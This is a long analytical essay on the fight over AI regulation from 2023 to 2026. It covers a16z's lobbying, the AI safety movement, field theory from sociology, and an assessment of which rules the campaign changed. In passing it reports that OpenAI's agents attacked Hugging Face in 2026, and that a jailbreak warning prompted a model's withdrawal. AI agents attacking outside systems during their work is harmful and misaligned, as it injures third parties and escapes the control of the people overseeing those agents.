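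The case against Exxon rests on documents showing that its own scientists forecast global warming accurately while the company publicly questioned it. Proving the same about the opponents of AI regulation would require evidence that they privately believed in a danger they publicly denied. Andreessen has complained about stagnation for years, which suggests that he means what he says. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic behaved even less like Exxon, since in 2023 they signed a public warning about the technology they were building.

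California's lawsuit against OpenAI is closer to the Exxon case, because the state accuses the company of knowing that its models were dangerous. If the suit goes to trial, internal documents may show what OpenAI's managers knew.

It is easier to show that opponents misdescribed the legislation they were fighting. a16z wrote that SB 1047 proposed "banning open source" and had passed with "nearly unanimous support". The bill contained no such ban, and in each house about a quarter of the members who voted on the final version opposed it. These claims misled people about a bill, which is less serious than hiding evidence of a danger.

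The firm says it built its political operation to defend entrepreneurs. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that Andreessen has dismissed publicity about AI risk as "propaganda" funded by "unaccountable dark money". Each side can fairly complain about the other's secret donations, since both election networks have non-profit arms that don't have to name their donors.

### Did the accusations change anyone's mind?

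Polls show that the public is suspicious of AI, but they did not measure views of safety campaigners' motives. In 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, asked people what would make them more comfortable with AI, and 72% chose laws and regulation, up from 62% in 2023. The question did not include any drawbacks of regulation or distinguish extinction from ordinary harms. In a 2026 NBC News poll, American voters felt worse on balance about AI than about ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency.

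Neither result suggests that attacks on the safety movement had made people relaxed about AI. But most people had probably never heard of Horizon or its donors, so the polls are a poor test of those attacks. Ipsos found growing doubt around the world about whether AI companies behave ethically. Safety advocates may have contributed to this doubt, but so may job losses and electricity bills. The advocates have little reason to claim credit, because existential risk came last among people's worries about AI in every demographic group in a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic.

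Some people in the AI industry blame its unpopularity on the safety movement. Fortune reports a complaint from August 2026 that Amodei had worsened the public's view of AI and so helped opponents of data centres.

People who debate AI at length seem to disagree about something other than motives. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used three language models to break down arguments about AI made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and 2026. The models sorted each premise by type, such as a fact, a forecast, a claim about causes or a value. The paper then paired optimistic arguments about extinction with pessimistic ones and looked for the "root" disagreements, those that would remain if the speakers settled all the others.

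| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Speakers disagreed about causes and forecasts far more than expected from how much they discussed them, and about facts and values less than expected. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

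Pointing to LeCun's employer or Yampolskiy's donors would not answer either question. But Koçak and colleagues studied only what guests said, not why they said it. An investor may honestly find a reassuring forecast more convincing because it is profitable. The researchers also warn that disputes over forecasts could become conflicts of identity, which evidence can't resolve. Repeated accusations of bad faith seem likely to have that effect.

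### Should safety advocates build a mass movement?

The attacks on funding also affected an argument within the safety movement about whether to seek mass support. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), Leicht argued that useful AI policies change too quickly for a mass movement to follow. A movement formed to demand a pause at GPT-4's level, for example, would by then have been asking for something unworkable. Leicht also argued that such a movement could not judge its methods by their results, as road safety campaigners do by counting deaths, because nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Leicht expected it to drift towards more tangible causes, such as jobs or hostility to big technology companies.

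Leicht also feared accusations of "astroturfing", or faking grassroots support. He thought the Senate had rejected the moratorium on state AI laws because senators believed the opposition was genuine. If safety donors had organised that opposition, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed it. Officials were already tracking the movement's money and ignoring advice that they could link to its main funders. Leicht preferred small groups that speak for a real constituency, as Encode does for young people.

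But staying small would not have prevented the accusation. That same month, a16z was already saying that what looked like a popular movement was often "a well-funded effort" against upstarts.

People who want a broader movement argue that expert advice has not been enough to counter the industry's money. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that AI safety would never outweigh the industry's dollars and influence "unless it is allied to constituencies" with power of their own. John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that explains extinction risk to the public, would start with people's existing worries, including those about their children and local data centres.

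Sherman's own career supports one of Leicht's warnings. The Center for AI Safety hired him to direct public engagement and parted with him about two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. In April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. The man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence, but Leicht had expected opponents to use this kind of connection.

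Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, told Transformer that radicals can either help moderates or discredit them. Insulate Britain, a climate group, annoyed the public by blocking roads, but researchers at her organisation credit it with drawing attention to home insulation. More moderate groups then won policy changes. Leicht answers that moderates benefit only when the public sees them as separate from the radicals, which is unlikely when the same donors may support both.

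Both camps could cite the votes against data centres in November 2026. The votes showed that anger about AI can win elections, as McCoy and Sherman believed. But the winning measures restricted data centres and did nothing about the safety of models, a shift in focus that Leicht had predicted.

### Breaking with the laboratories

Other safety advocates think their movement's worst mistake was befriending the AI companies. Daniel Filan, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, described the problem in an earlier survey of safety experts. He said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong".

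*Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that effective altruists have become too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has written in the same magazine, AI Frontiers, that some utilitarians at the companies might risk human extinction to create a universe full of happy machines. So safety advocates now accuse AI companies of wanting machines to replace people, an outcome the founders of e/acc openly accepted in 2022.

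Safety campaigners who broke with the AI companies would lose useful allies and perhaps some donors. Safety researchers inside the laboratories have won more computing power for their work, and Anthropic's support helped legislators answer the claim that no developer could operate under SB 1047. But the campaigners would be much harder to portray as sincere people serving Anthropic's commercial interests.

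On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because the company warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision that February to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. The center's *AISN #86* newsletter reported more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute.

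Some accelerationists also signed the statement, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The statement accuses Anthropic of not acting on its own warnings. A safety researcher who agrees may conclude that the company should slow down, while an accelerationist who agrees may conclude that it should stop frightening legislators.

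## Is the campaign a defence by incumbents?

Each side describes the other as the establishment. Andreessen presents a16z as the defender of small companies against dominant ones. Doug Calidas is chief lobbyist of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which opposes a16z's efforts against state AI laws. He told Birnbaum and Seddiq that a16z may be the most powerful single lobby he has seen in recent years. Fligstein and McAdam's theory offers a way to check these claims because it predicts how incumbents, the actors with disproportionate influence over a field's rules, will behave.

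Whether the campaign is a defence by incumbents depends on the field being considered. Fligstein and McAdam hold that the boundaries of fields shift with the issue at stake, so a company can dominate one field while trailing in another. Three fields matter here. In machine-learning research, people compete for discoveries and professional standing. In the AI industry, companies compete for customers and capital. In Washington, companies compete with campaigners and officials over federal rules.

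### Who led in each field

Less than ten years ago, a university could train a language model on a few graphics chips. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* points out that an academic laboratory could in theory have made the breakthrough behind GPT, but OpenAI made it in 2018. As models grew, the companies that could afford to train them gained influence over research. Meanwhile, people who feared extinction from AI had built their own intellectual community, largely outside academia.

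| Machine-learning research | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Incumbent: had senior scientists and a model, LLaMA, that academics could study | Incumbent: trains leading models and publishes some of them |
| OpenAI | Incumbent: had made the GPT breakthrough | Incumbent: runs experiments that universities can't afford |
| Anthropic | Rising incumbent: already one of three leading laboratories, though only two years old | Incumbent: its models are among the best |
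| Andreessen Horowitz | Outside: funded companies but did no research | Outside: still an investor |
| Small open-model developers | Challengers: gave researchers models to inspect, but not the best ones | Challengers: now trail Chinese developers too |
| e/acc writers | Outside: had a doctrine but no research programme | Outside: still have no research programme |
| Safety non-profits | Challengers: worked largely outside academia | Challengers, partly absorbed: companies employ many safety researchers |

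Meta's position has changed the most in the industry, and it now competes with both open and closed models. After withholding its leading model in the spring of 2026, it returned to open weights in August with Muse Glimmer, which is small enough to run on a personal computer. Zuckerberg said that Meta could resume open releases now that its new AI division was up and running, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). In October the company published Muse Spark Open, a few days after introducing Muse Wonder, a closed model. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) judged Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model of the time by a wide margin and placed Muse Wonder close to the best models from OpenAI and Google.

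| AI industry | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Challenger: gave models away while it trailed the companies selling them | Incumbent: its closed models are close to the best |
| OpenAI | Incumbent: GPT-4 set the standard for rivals | Incumbent: still a leader, with more rivals |
| Anthropic | Lesser incumbent: a leading laboratory with far fewer users than OpenAI | Incumbent: has leading models and a stock market listing |
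| Andreessen Horowitz | Mixed: backed large laboratories and their small rivals | Incumbent: has invested in 10 of the world's 15 most valuable venture-backed private companies |
| Small open-model developers | Challengers: offered free alternatives to closed models | Challengers: compete with Meta and Chinese developers as well |
| e/acc writers | Challengers at most: Verdon's chip start-up was new | Challengers at most: his firm is not a leading chip maker |
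| Safety non-profits | Outside: sold no AI products | Outside: sell none, though developers have borrowed their ideas |

Washington had hardly any established AI policy in 2023, so nobody was yet fully an incumbent. Fligstein and McAdam expect groups from neighbouring fields to move into an unsettled area like this. a16z came from cryptocurrency lobbying, and many safety campaigners came from effective altruism. By early 2026, a former White House official had told Birnbaum and Seddiq that a16z had a veto over nearly every AI proposal. A White House spokesman replied that only the president has a veto.

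| AI policy in Washington | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Established lobby on the defensive: senators demanded that it explain the LLaMA leak | Incumbent: spends more on lobbying than other AI developers, and Zuckerberg sits on the president's science council |
| OpenAI | Leading voice: two senators proposed the licensing body it had asked for | Incumbent with limits: well connected, but had to restrict a launch |
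| Anthropic | Influential: its head signed the extinction statement, and it helped found the Frontier Model Forum | Rich challenger: lobbies heavily, but officials forced it to withdraw two models |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Newcomer: registered to lobby that year | Incumbent: officials consult it first |
| Small open-model developers | Challengers: had public letters but few lobbyists | Challengers: politicians want American open models, but richer companies have more access |
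| e/acc writers | Outsiders: had followers but almost no organisation | Outsiders: investors, not the founders, took government posts |
| Safety non-profits | Leading voice: helped set the agenda, and donors paid for advisers in Congress | Challengers: lost Biden's order but have money and allies |

Some of these placings are debatable. Meta was already one of the world's richest companies in 2023, so anyone who defines the industry as technology in general would call it an incumbent throughout. The 2026 placings in Washington may not last. *Organizations and strategic action fields* quotes Fligstein and McAdam's later book, which defines a stable field as one whose main actors can sustain themselves and the field for a fairly long time. In AI policy, the safety non-profits and a16z largely swapped positions in three years.

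### Do the opponents of safety rules behave like incumbents?

Fligstein and McAdam expect incumbents to claim most of a field's resources. This fits OpenAI and Meta in the industry, but it is harder to apply in Washington. a16z manages a great deal of money, but wealthy technology donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the safety movement over the previous decade, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Both sides made this money elsewhere, not through their positions in Washington, and a rich newcomer could do the same.

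Despite their funding, the safety groups had not built a large audience of their own. ControlAI, a British non-profit, got just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026, but 1.6 million for a single paid collaboration with an established creator. An organisation with real standing would probably not have needed to pay to reach someone else's audience.

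A defence by incumbents would protect arrangements that already suit them. When the campaign began, American developers could release a model without anyone's permission, and a16z wanted to keep it that way. Effective accelerationists also trusted an old institution, the market. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises them for wanting to run twenty-first-century technology with an eighteenth-century economic system.

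In its *Little Tech Agenda*, a16z defended the status quo on AI development but wanted to change government policy on most other subjects, as challengers usually do.

We would expect a threatened incumbent to turn to its allies in government, and the campaign for federal preemption of state AI laws fits this well. When Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the defence bill in late 2025, the first person they called outside government was Collin McCune, a16z's chief lobbyist, a senior aide told Birnbaum and Seddiq. McCune helped coordinate the effort with David Sacks and the Republican leaders in Congress. In November, Andreessen called a patchwork of fifty state laws a "startup killer", according to Revolving Door Project. After Congress left preemption out of the bill, a16z helped the administration draft the December executive order, according to a person close to the White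 House who spoke to Birnbaum and Seddiq.

Challengers, like incumbents, turn to the state. Fligstein, in *The Theory of Fields and Its Application to Corporate Governance*, writes that they "frequently enlist the state" to support their plans. Nearly everyone in the AI dispute has done so. Safety non-profits asked for licensing. According to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic lobbied for help against large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model. Zuckerberg wanted the government to leave distillation alone and help the industry build power supplies faster.

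Asking the government for help therefore proves little. What a firm asks for and how officials respond are more informative. a16z asked the federal government to remove a threat to arrangements it liked, and officials included the firm in the planning. This is good evidence that a16z had become an incumbent by late 2025. However, preemption would also have taken power from the states, and the Republican governors who resisted it were defending an older arrangement than a16z was.

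Fligstein and McAdam expect incumbents to copy their challengers, absorb them, or divide them by winning some over with concessions. A week after Trump signed the December order, a16z offered Congress its own proposal for federal AI rules, The Daily Upside reported. It would require developers to disclose some information about their models, which resembles a mild version of what California had just enacted. Calidas complained that developers would have to reveal only the most basic facts. Two congressional aides told Birnbaum and Seddiq that leading Republicans were using the proposal as their starting point.

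Republicans also offered to leave state child-protection laws in place, perhaps to separate parents' groups from people worried about extinction, or perhaps just to win conservative votes. The two explanations are hard to tell apart, because a concession that wins over one opponent usually isolates another.

The closed laboratories took in far more of the safety movement's people and ideas than investors did. Transformer describes the movement's traditional strategy as an "inside game", in which advocates take jobs at leading laboratories, in government and at think tanks. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which is hostile to the movement, finds that the movement's ideas about catastrophe have shaped the risk frameworks that developers publish.

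One could also say that the safety movement had captured the laboratories. One way to decide between these interpretations is to look at which side gave way when their aims conflicted. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, which suggests that commercial pressure was stronger there than the movement's influence.

### Where did the new ideas come from?

The theory's riskiest prediction is about ideas. In Proposition 15, Fligstein and McAdam predict that skilled incumbents will defend the status quo, so a new "frame", or way of understanding the field, will come from challengers or from outsiders who invade it. The AI dispute supports one of these two claims more strongly than the other.

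Effective accelerationism is hard to explain if the whole campaign was a defence by incumbents. Its founders were pseudonymous engineers with no influence in Washington, and their late-night conversations began well before a16z started lobbying on AI. An established group defending familiar rules would not obviously need a new vocabulary, especially one for describing a future in which machines replace people.

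The proposition is consistent with this if outsiders invented the frame and an incumbent then adopted the useful parts. But the parts that reached government were not especially new. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) studies how AI executives talk and describes how a lively debate about safety and ethics gave way to an emphasis on rapid innovation and competition between countries. It finds an early sign of this shift at the Seoul summit in May 2024, where 16 companies made safety commitments but governments added innovation to the agenda. This sequence does not establish what caused the shift, and the American president changed partway through. Still, officials needed little help from e/acc to argue that America should innovate faster than China.

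Proposition 15 fits the laboratories less well, because Altman and Dario Amodei both proposed changing the existing rules, under which their companies were doing well. Altman asked for licensing in May 2023, when OpenAI led the industry. In September 2026, when Anthropic was also a leader, Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up.

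The laboratories did not originate these ideas, however. The pause letter had called for a slowdown and new regulators in March 2023, and a RAND researcher was circulating a licensing proposal in April. The new frames therefore came from outside the leading companies, as the proposition predicts, but its prediction that incumbents will defend the status quo fails.

An incumbent may have a selfish interest in restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two rival firms that choose whether to race or hold back. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research or institutions, rises at a fixed rate. If the most capable model gets ahead of the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk grows as the gap widens. The firms are more likely to hold back if safety work advances quickly, if a given gap carries a higher risk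 of disaster, or if they care more about future profits.

In a version of the model where risk rises in proportion to the gap between capabilities and safety, both firms may still race even if safety work advances almost as fast as capabilities can. Each fears losing to the other, so they would have to coordinate to avoid a race. A leading company in that position might reasonably ask for a common rule, but the model can't establish whether that was Amodei's reason for asking.

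### Four accounts of the conflict

#### Incumbents defending free release

On this account, rich companies and investors fought to keep their freedom to release whatever they built. The best evidence is the push for federal preemption of state AI laws, together with a16z's access to the officials who pursued it. Meta's changes of policy also fit this account. A company that believed in open release would not have withheld its best model in 2026, but Meta consistently defended its right to decide whether to publish its weights without a regulator deciding for it.

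The idea that the campaign is a defence by incumbents doesn't fit 2023 well. a16z had only just begun lobbying, and universities and volunteer programmers had as much reason as any large company to want models released freely.

#### Challengers to the closed laboratories

In a long essay in August 2026, Zuckerberg warned against letting a few companies or governments control superintelligence. He wrote that most other laboratories were building AI for institutions, and that power would shift towards institutions if those laboratories led. According to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026), Meta had struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which had not made openness their main approach.

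Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's president and a16z both funded Leading the Future from the start. This is strong evidence against the view that the campaign is a revolt against the closed laboratories, because the president of one would not normally fund such a revolt.

Meta's conduct towards smaller open developers is also hard to reconcile with this story. In October 2026, Reflection and Mistral announced their new models' scores, but Meta published the weights of a better model before either company had released its own. Meta's licence required a separate agreement from any company that used Muse Spark Open in its products and earned more than $20 million a month. Lambert thinks many users will ignore the terms, but they show that Meta intended to keep some control over businesses that built on its model.

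#### A split among incumbents

Goldstone and Useem (2012) point out in *Putting Values and Institutions Back into the Theory of Strategic Action Fields* that much political conflict is between powerful groups. The AI industry has many examples. OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed over SB 53, and people at the two companies paid for opposing election campaigns. Microsoft and Amazon would have accepted compromises on federal rules that a16z rejected.

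Alliances also change with the issue. OpenAI's president sided with a16z on elections, but his company sided with Anthropic on distillation, where Meta opposed both. One would expect this of powerful companies that each have several interests. A group united by its exclusion from power would have more reason to stay together.

Describing the campaign as a defence by incumbents leaves out the people who started the argument. Effective accelerationists, Mozilla and the safety non-profits all cared about the outcome, though none of them owned a leading model. The description also cannot explain why effective accelerationism began in 2022, before the companies had divided over regulation.

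#### Safety advocates as outsiders

In the last account, the roles are reversed, with the safety movement as the invader of a settled field and its opponents as the incumbents. Fligstein's own example of such an invasion is the American "shareholder value" movement of the 1980s. For most of the twentieth century, managers of large companies decided which businesses would buy which. High inflation and slow growth in the 1970s then cut the companies' profits and share prices. Investors outside the managers' circle blamed the managers and offered a new theory, that a company's purpose was to raise its value for shareholders. They bought companies whose managers resisted, and eventually became the new incumbents.

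On this reading, ChatGPT and GPT-4 were the shock, and extinction risk was the new theory. Safety researchers had their own institutions and were not bound by the customs of academic computer science, such as publishing results and code freely. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography of this community by Ahmed and colleagues, who found a close-knit group that relied heavily on trust and reputation and had more influence on policy than its size would suggest.

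This describes machine-learning research fairly well, because that field had settled customs to disrupt, but Washington had little AI policy to disrupt. The shareholder comparison fits a16z as well as the safety movement. In 2023 the firm was a rich newcomer to lobbying, with a theory about whom the government should protect, and within three years it had replaced the safety movement as the administration's preferred adviser. If the comparison fits both sides, it can't be used to tell which was the intruder.

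### Could this case refute the theory?

Goldstone and Useem think the theory is too simple as well as too flexible. They call the claim that new frames come from challengers or invaders "plainly false", and argue that incumbents launch social change more often than challengers do. Toyota's leaders reorganised factory work to compete with General Motors. Mikhail Gorbachev began reforming the Soviet Union before its opponents had much effect. Altman's and Amodei's proposals are less dramatic examples, and also weaker, because both men took up ideas that were already in circulation.

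A second objection is that the state has purposes of its own. Fligstein and McAdam treat government action as a possible shock, but Goldstone and Useem want to give it a more independent role. Events in June 2026 support Goldstone and Useem. The administration that had worked with a16z on preemption used export controls against an American company's models because officials were worried about hacking. This served neither a16z's general position nor Anthropic's, and a theory built around incumbents and challengers does little to explain when officials will act on their own.

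Goldstone and Useem also accuse Fligstein and McAdam of ignoring values and identities "entirely", which is only partly fair. The original article discusses shared identities at length, though mostly as a way for skilled leaders to persuade others to cooperate, and it says little about values. In the AI dispute, values seem to have affected what people wanted in the first place. O'Farrell was a16z's first hired general partner, yet he came to see its political campaign as a threat to democracy. Bannon and Sacks supported the same president but disagreed about whether AI companies should have more freedom. Their positions in the field would not have predicted these views.

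Values can be as flexible an explanation as incumbency, because one can always find a belief that matches what somebody did. They are a more convincing explanation when the belief came before the interest, as Andreessen's complaints about stagnation came before the laws his firm fought. So values explain his general hostility to regulation better than they explain the firm's detailed positions on thresholds and preemption.

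Goldstone noted in an earlier work that some countermovements support neither incumbents nor challengers but oppose a particular group or change. The founders of e/acc fit this description, since they distrusted both large laboratories and governments and agreed most clearly on whom they disliked.

The most serious objection is that the theory may be impossible to test. Goldstone and Useem say that terms like "actions of the state" are too vague to measure. Applying the theory to AI raises the same problem. If OpenAI's request for licensing seems to contradict the theory, a defender can reply that the field was still emerging and had no incumbents. If a16z behaves like an incumbent in Washington and a challenger elsewhere, the defender can draw the field's boundary differently.

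Goldstone and Useem recommend naming the expected events in advance and then looking for them in the record. In their own work on prisons, they expected riots where officials disagreed among themselves. They found that riots did follow failures of cooperation between states, wardens and staff, and did not simply occur wherever prisoners had organised.

To run a similar test for AI, researchers would take the companies in the industry at the end of 2022 and rank them by AI revenue or spending on computing. They would then list every major proposal to change the rules, identify who first proposed it, and record how each leading company responded. If the leaders supported most of the proposals that would have bound them, the claim that incumbents defend the status quo would fail for this industry. Nobody has done this, and a handful of well-known bills is too small a sample to settle the question.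 One industry also could not refute a theory about fields in general. At most, it could show that the theory is a poor guide to new industries whose leaders fear their own products.

### A judgement for each field

In machine-learning research, the campaign was partly a defence by incumbents, who were protecting professional customs more than wealth. Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li, all established scientists, objected to restrictions on open models, but Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who were at least as established, took the other side. The dispute is best described as a split among senior researchers, which began when safety advocates from outside academia persuaded some of them. Investors and e/acc writers matter little in this field.

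In the AI industry, the opposition of 2023 consisted mainly of challengers. Meta was behind, Mistral was new, and most start-ups depended on somebody else's model. That changed once OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and its president helped to fund Leading the Future. By 2026 the main conflict was among incumbents, and small open developers were still in a weak position whichever company won. Counting Meta's advertising business as part of the same field would make Meta an incumbent in 2023 too, but it would not change the position of the small developers.

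In Washington, the campaign began as an entry by newcomers and had become a defence by incumbents by late 2025, when a16z was helping to write the order against state laws that threatened its preferred rules. The evidence for this is stronger than for either of the other fields, though much of it comes from unnamed officials. The firm's position depends heavily on Republican control, which ends in Congress in January 2027. It has prepared somewhat for that change. In spring 2025, Andreessen and his partner Chris Dixon accepted an invitation from moderate Democrats to a policy conference on AI and cryptocurrency, which several House Democrats attended.

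## How did the campaign change the terms on which AI is governed?

A firm can have access to every official in Washington without changing the rules. To see what the campaign achieved, it helps to compare the serious proposals of 2023 with the rules in force on 1 July 2025, when the Senate struck out the moratorium on state laws, and in December 2026.

| Issue | Proposals and rules in 2023 | 1 July 2025 | December 2026 |
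|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | A federal agency to license the most capable models | None | No licensing law, but Washington reviews leading US models case by case |
| Testing before release | Compulsory audits; Biden's order made developers share test results | Voluntary in the US; EU duty a month away | Voluntary on paper in the US; EU duty in force for the largest models |
| Liability | Developers to pay for harm their models cause | No AI-specific US law | No AI-specific US law; California is suing OpenAI under general laws |
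| Computation thresholds | 10²⁶ operations in Biden's order, 10²⁵ in the EU deal | None in force in the US; 10²⁵ in the EU | 10²⁶ in California, with full duties only above $500 million in revenue; 10²⁵ in the EU |
| Open weights | Licences or staged release for the riskiest models | No US limits | No US limits, and federal encouragement; full EU duties above 10²⁵ |
| Transparency | Registration and published information about models | Voluntary in the US; EU duty a month away | Binding in California and the EU; New York follows in January 2027 |
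| Incident reporting | A public record of serious failures | No binding duty for frontier models | Binding in California and the EU |

American rules were at their weakest in mid-2025 and have since regained some of their strength. A large developer now has more binding duties than it had under Biden, but most of the American ones require it to disclose information, such as its safety plan or any accidents. The stronger ideas of 2023, which would have let officials block a release or victims collect damages, have not become American law.

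The campaign is only one possible cause of the changes in the table. The 2024 election, competition with China, DeepSeek's success, the accidents of 2026 and the growing power of the models could each explain some of them. But some of these events came too late to explain particular changes. DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked Biden's order, so R1 cannot explain the repeal. Newsom had already vetoed SB 1047, so R1 cannot explain that either. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, after the June order and the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models, so the attack cannot explain those changes.

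Below, high confidence means the timing and a document both support one cause, and no other cause fits as well. Medium confidence means another cause remains plausible, and low confidence means the result would probably have happened anyway.

### Licensing and testing

AI licensing never came close to a vote. Congress passes few technology laws, so the idea would probably have failed without organised opponents, and we have low confidence that the campaign stopped it. We have high confidence that Trump's election explains the end of the reporting duty Biden imposed better than lobbying does, because Trump had promised the repeal in 2023 and carried it out on his first day in office.

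The campaign probably had more effect on the executive order of June 2026. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) reports that Trump had invited AI executives to the Oval Office to see him sign a version in late May, then abruptly postponed the signing. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that he did not want to threaten America's lead over China.

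Accounts differ on how much Trump had given up by the time he signed the order. The Next Web says the earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, compared with 30 days of voluntary testing in the final order. But Axios calls the delayed scheme voluntary, and Lennett found the two texts nearly identical. Opponents of licensing had been making the China argument for three years, and some of them worked in the White House, but Trump hardly needed their prompting to be concerned about China. Medium confidence seems right for the claim that the campaign helped soften the text.

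Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to restrict its models. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that dislikes AI regulation, called this "the mandatory preclearance regime that order disclaimed". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that a warning from Amazon about a jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards) apparently prompted the decision, and that the decision was not based on formal testing.

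The return of government review was the campaign's clearest defeat, and the models' growing capabilities very likely caused it. The Center for American Progress traces the whole process to the announcement of Mythos in April. No election had intervened by then, and the Hugging Face attack had not yet happened, so neither could have started it.

The campaign may still have affected how that review was done. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blamed the lack of preparation on dismissiveness about the risks and told Politico that the result was an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", PYMNTS reports. The same attitude may also have contributed to the loss of an export rule that Biden's officials issued in January 2025. The rule would have required licences to send the weights of the most powerful closed models abroad, but exempted published weights. The Commerce Department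 withdrew it that May, saying it would have "stifled American innovation", according to Just Security. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the withdrawal also removed the category in which Commerce could have listed a model like Mythos, so officials who wanted to control one a year later had to improvise.

Khan served in the administration whose rules Trump scrapped. He overstates the case, because the government's testing centre kept examining models throughout. Nvidia and other chip makers also fought the export rule, which mostly concerned their products. Confidence that the campaign caused the improvisation is therefore low to medium.

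Proposals for compulsory testing have meanwhile returned to Congress. The Obernolte–Trahan draft of June 2026 would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), whereas SB 1047 would have required one a year. The draft would also have suspended state laws, and House Democrats rejected it within hours. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the June order had created the framework for a workable system and lacked only a requirement to use it.

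### Liability, disclosure and incident reports

The campaign's strongest claim to have changed the law is Newsom's veto in California in September 2024. Trump's victory, DeepSeek and the accidents of 2026 all came later, so they can't explain it. Newsom's national ambitions and his state's dependence on the industry still could, so the claim that the campaign caused the veto merits medium confidence.

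The assembly committee's own list attributes the late changes to SB 53 to the opposition. This is unusually direct evidence about lobbying, so we have high confidence that the campaign narrowed the bill.

The campaign probably made the difference in California, but not everywhere, since liability proposals have also done badly where the American investors have little influence. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed directive on AI liability because it saw no prospect of agreement. Legislators may simply find it hard to agree who should pay for a machine's mistakes.

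Investors and trade groups opposed the transparency requirements in SB 53, but Newsom signed the bill. Their earlier success against a stronger bill still influenced what he signed, since the working group that recommended disclosure would not have existed without his veto of that bill. Confidence is medium that the campaign changed the law from requiring precautions to requiring disclosure, because a cautious governor might have preferred disclosure anyway.

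Some developers now publish more than any American law requires. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. The company also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations the same kind of access as its internal risk assessors. Unlike legally required disclosure, these measures are voluntary, and the company can stop them at any time.

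Support for incident reporting has spread to former opponents. A House Republican had introduced a bill on it by late June 2026, and in September OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common reporting protocols. The Hugging Face attack can help explain OpenAI's call, but not the earlier bill.

### Thresholds and open weights

Investors wanted to replace the test based on computing power with one based on revenue, but California and New York kept the computing threshold and added a revenue threshold. Legislators raised the revenue figure in SB 53 late in the process, so the opposition very likely caused the increase.

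Technical progress may do that instead. In early December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, in many cases far fewer (机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's disclosures).

SB 53 counts the computation used in later training as well as in the first run. A model that took 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train and another 5 × 10²⁵ to refine would total 1.1 × 10²⁶ and fall under the law. A model that took half as much at each stage would not, however capable it was. The EU's lower threshold should still cover most such models, and the Commission can add others. California's law has no similar provision. This gap could release developers from more duties than any amendment the investors won, though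 no lobbyist arranged it.

Until January 2025, the universities, Mozilla and their allies were opposing proposals for licences and staged release of open-weights models. Biden's Commerce Department accepted much of their reasoning in July 2024, including the idea of marginal risk, even though Biden took AI safety seriously. The coalition very likely shaped the terms of that decision. It is less certain that it changed the decision itself, because officials had little evidence of harm to justify restrictions.

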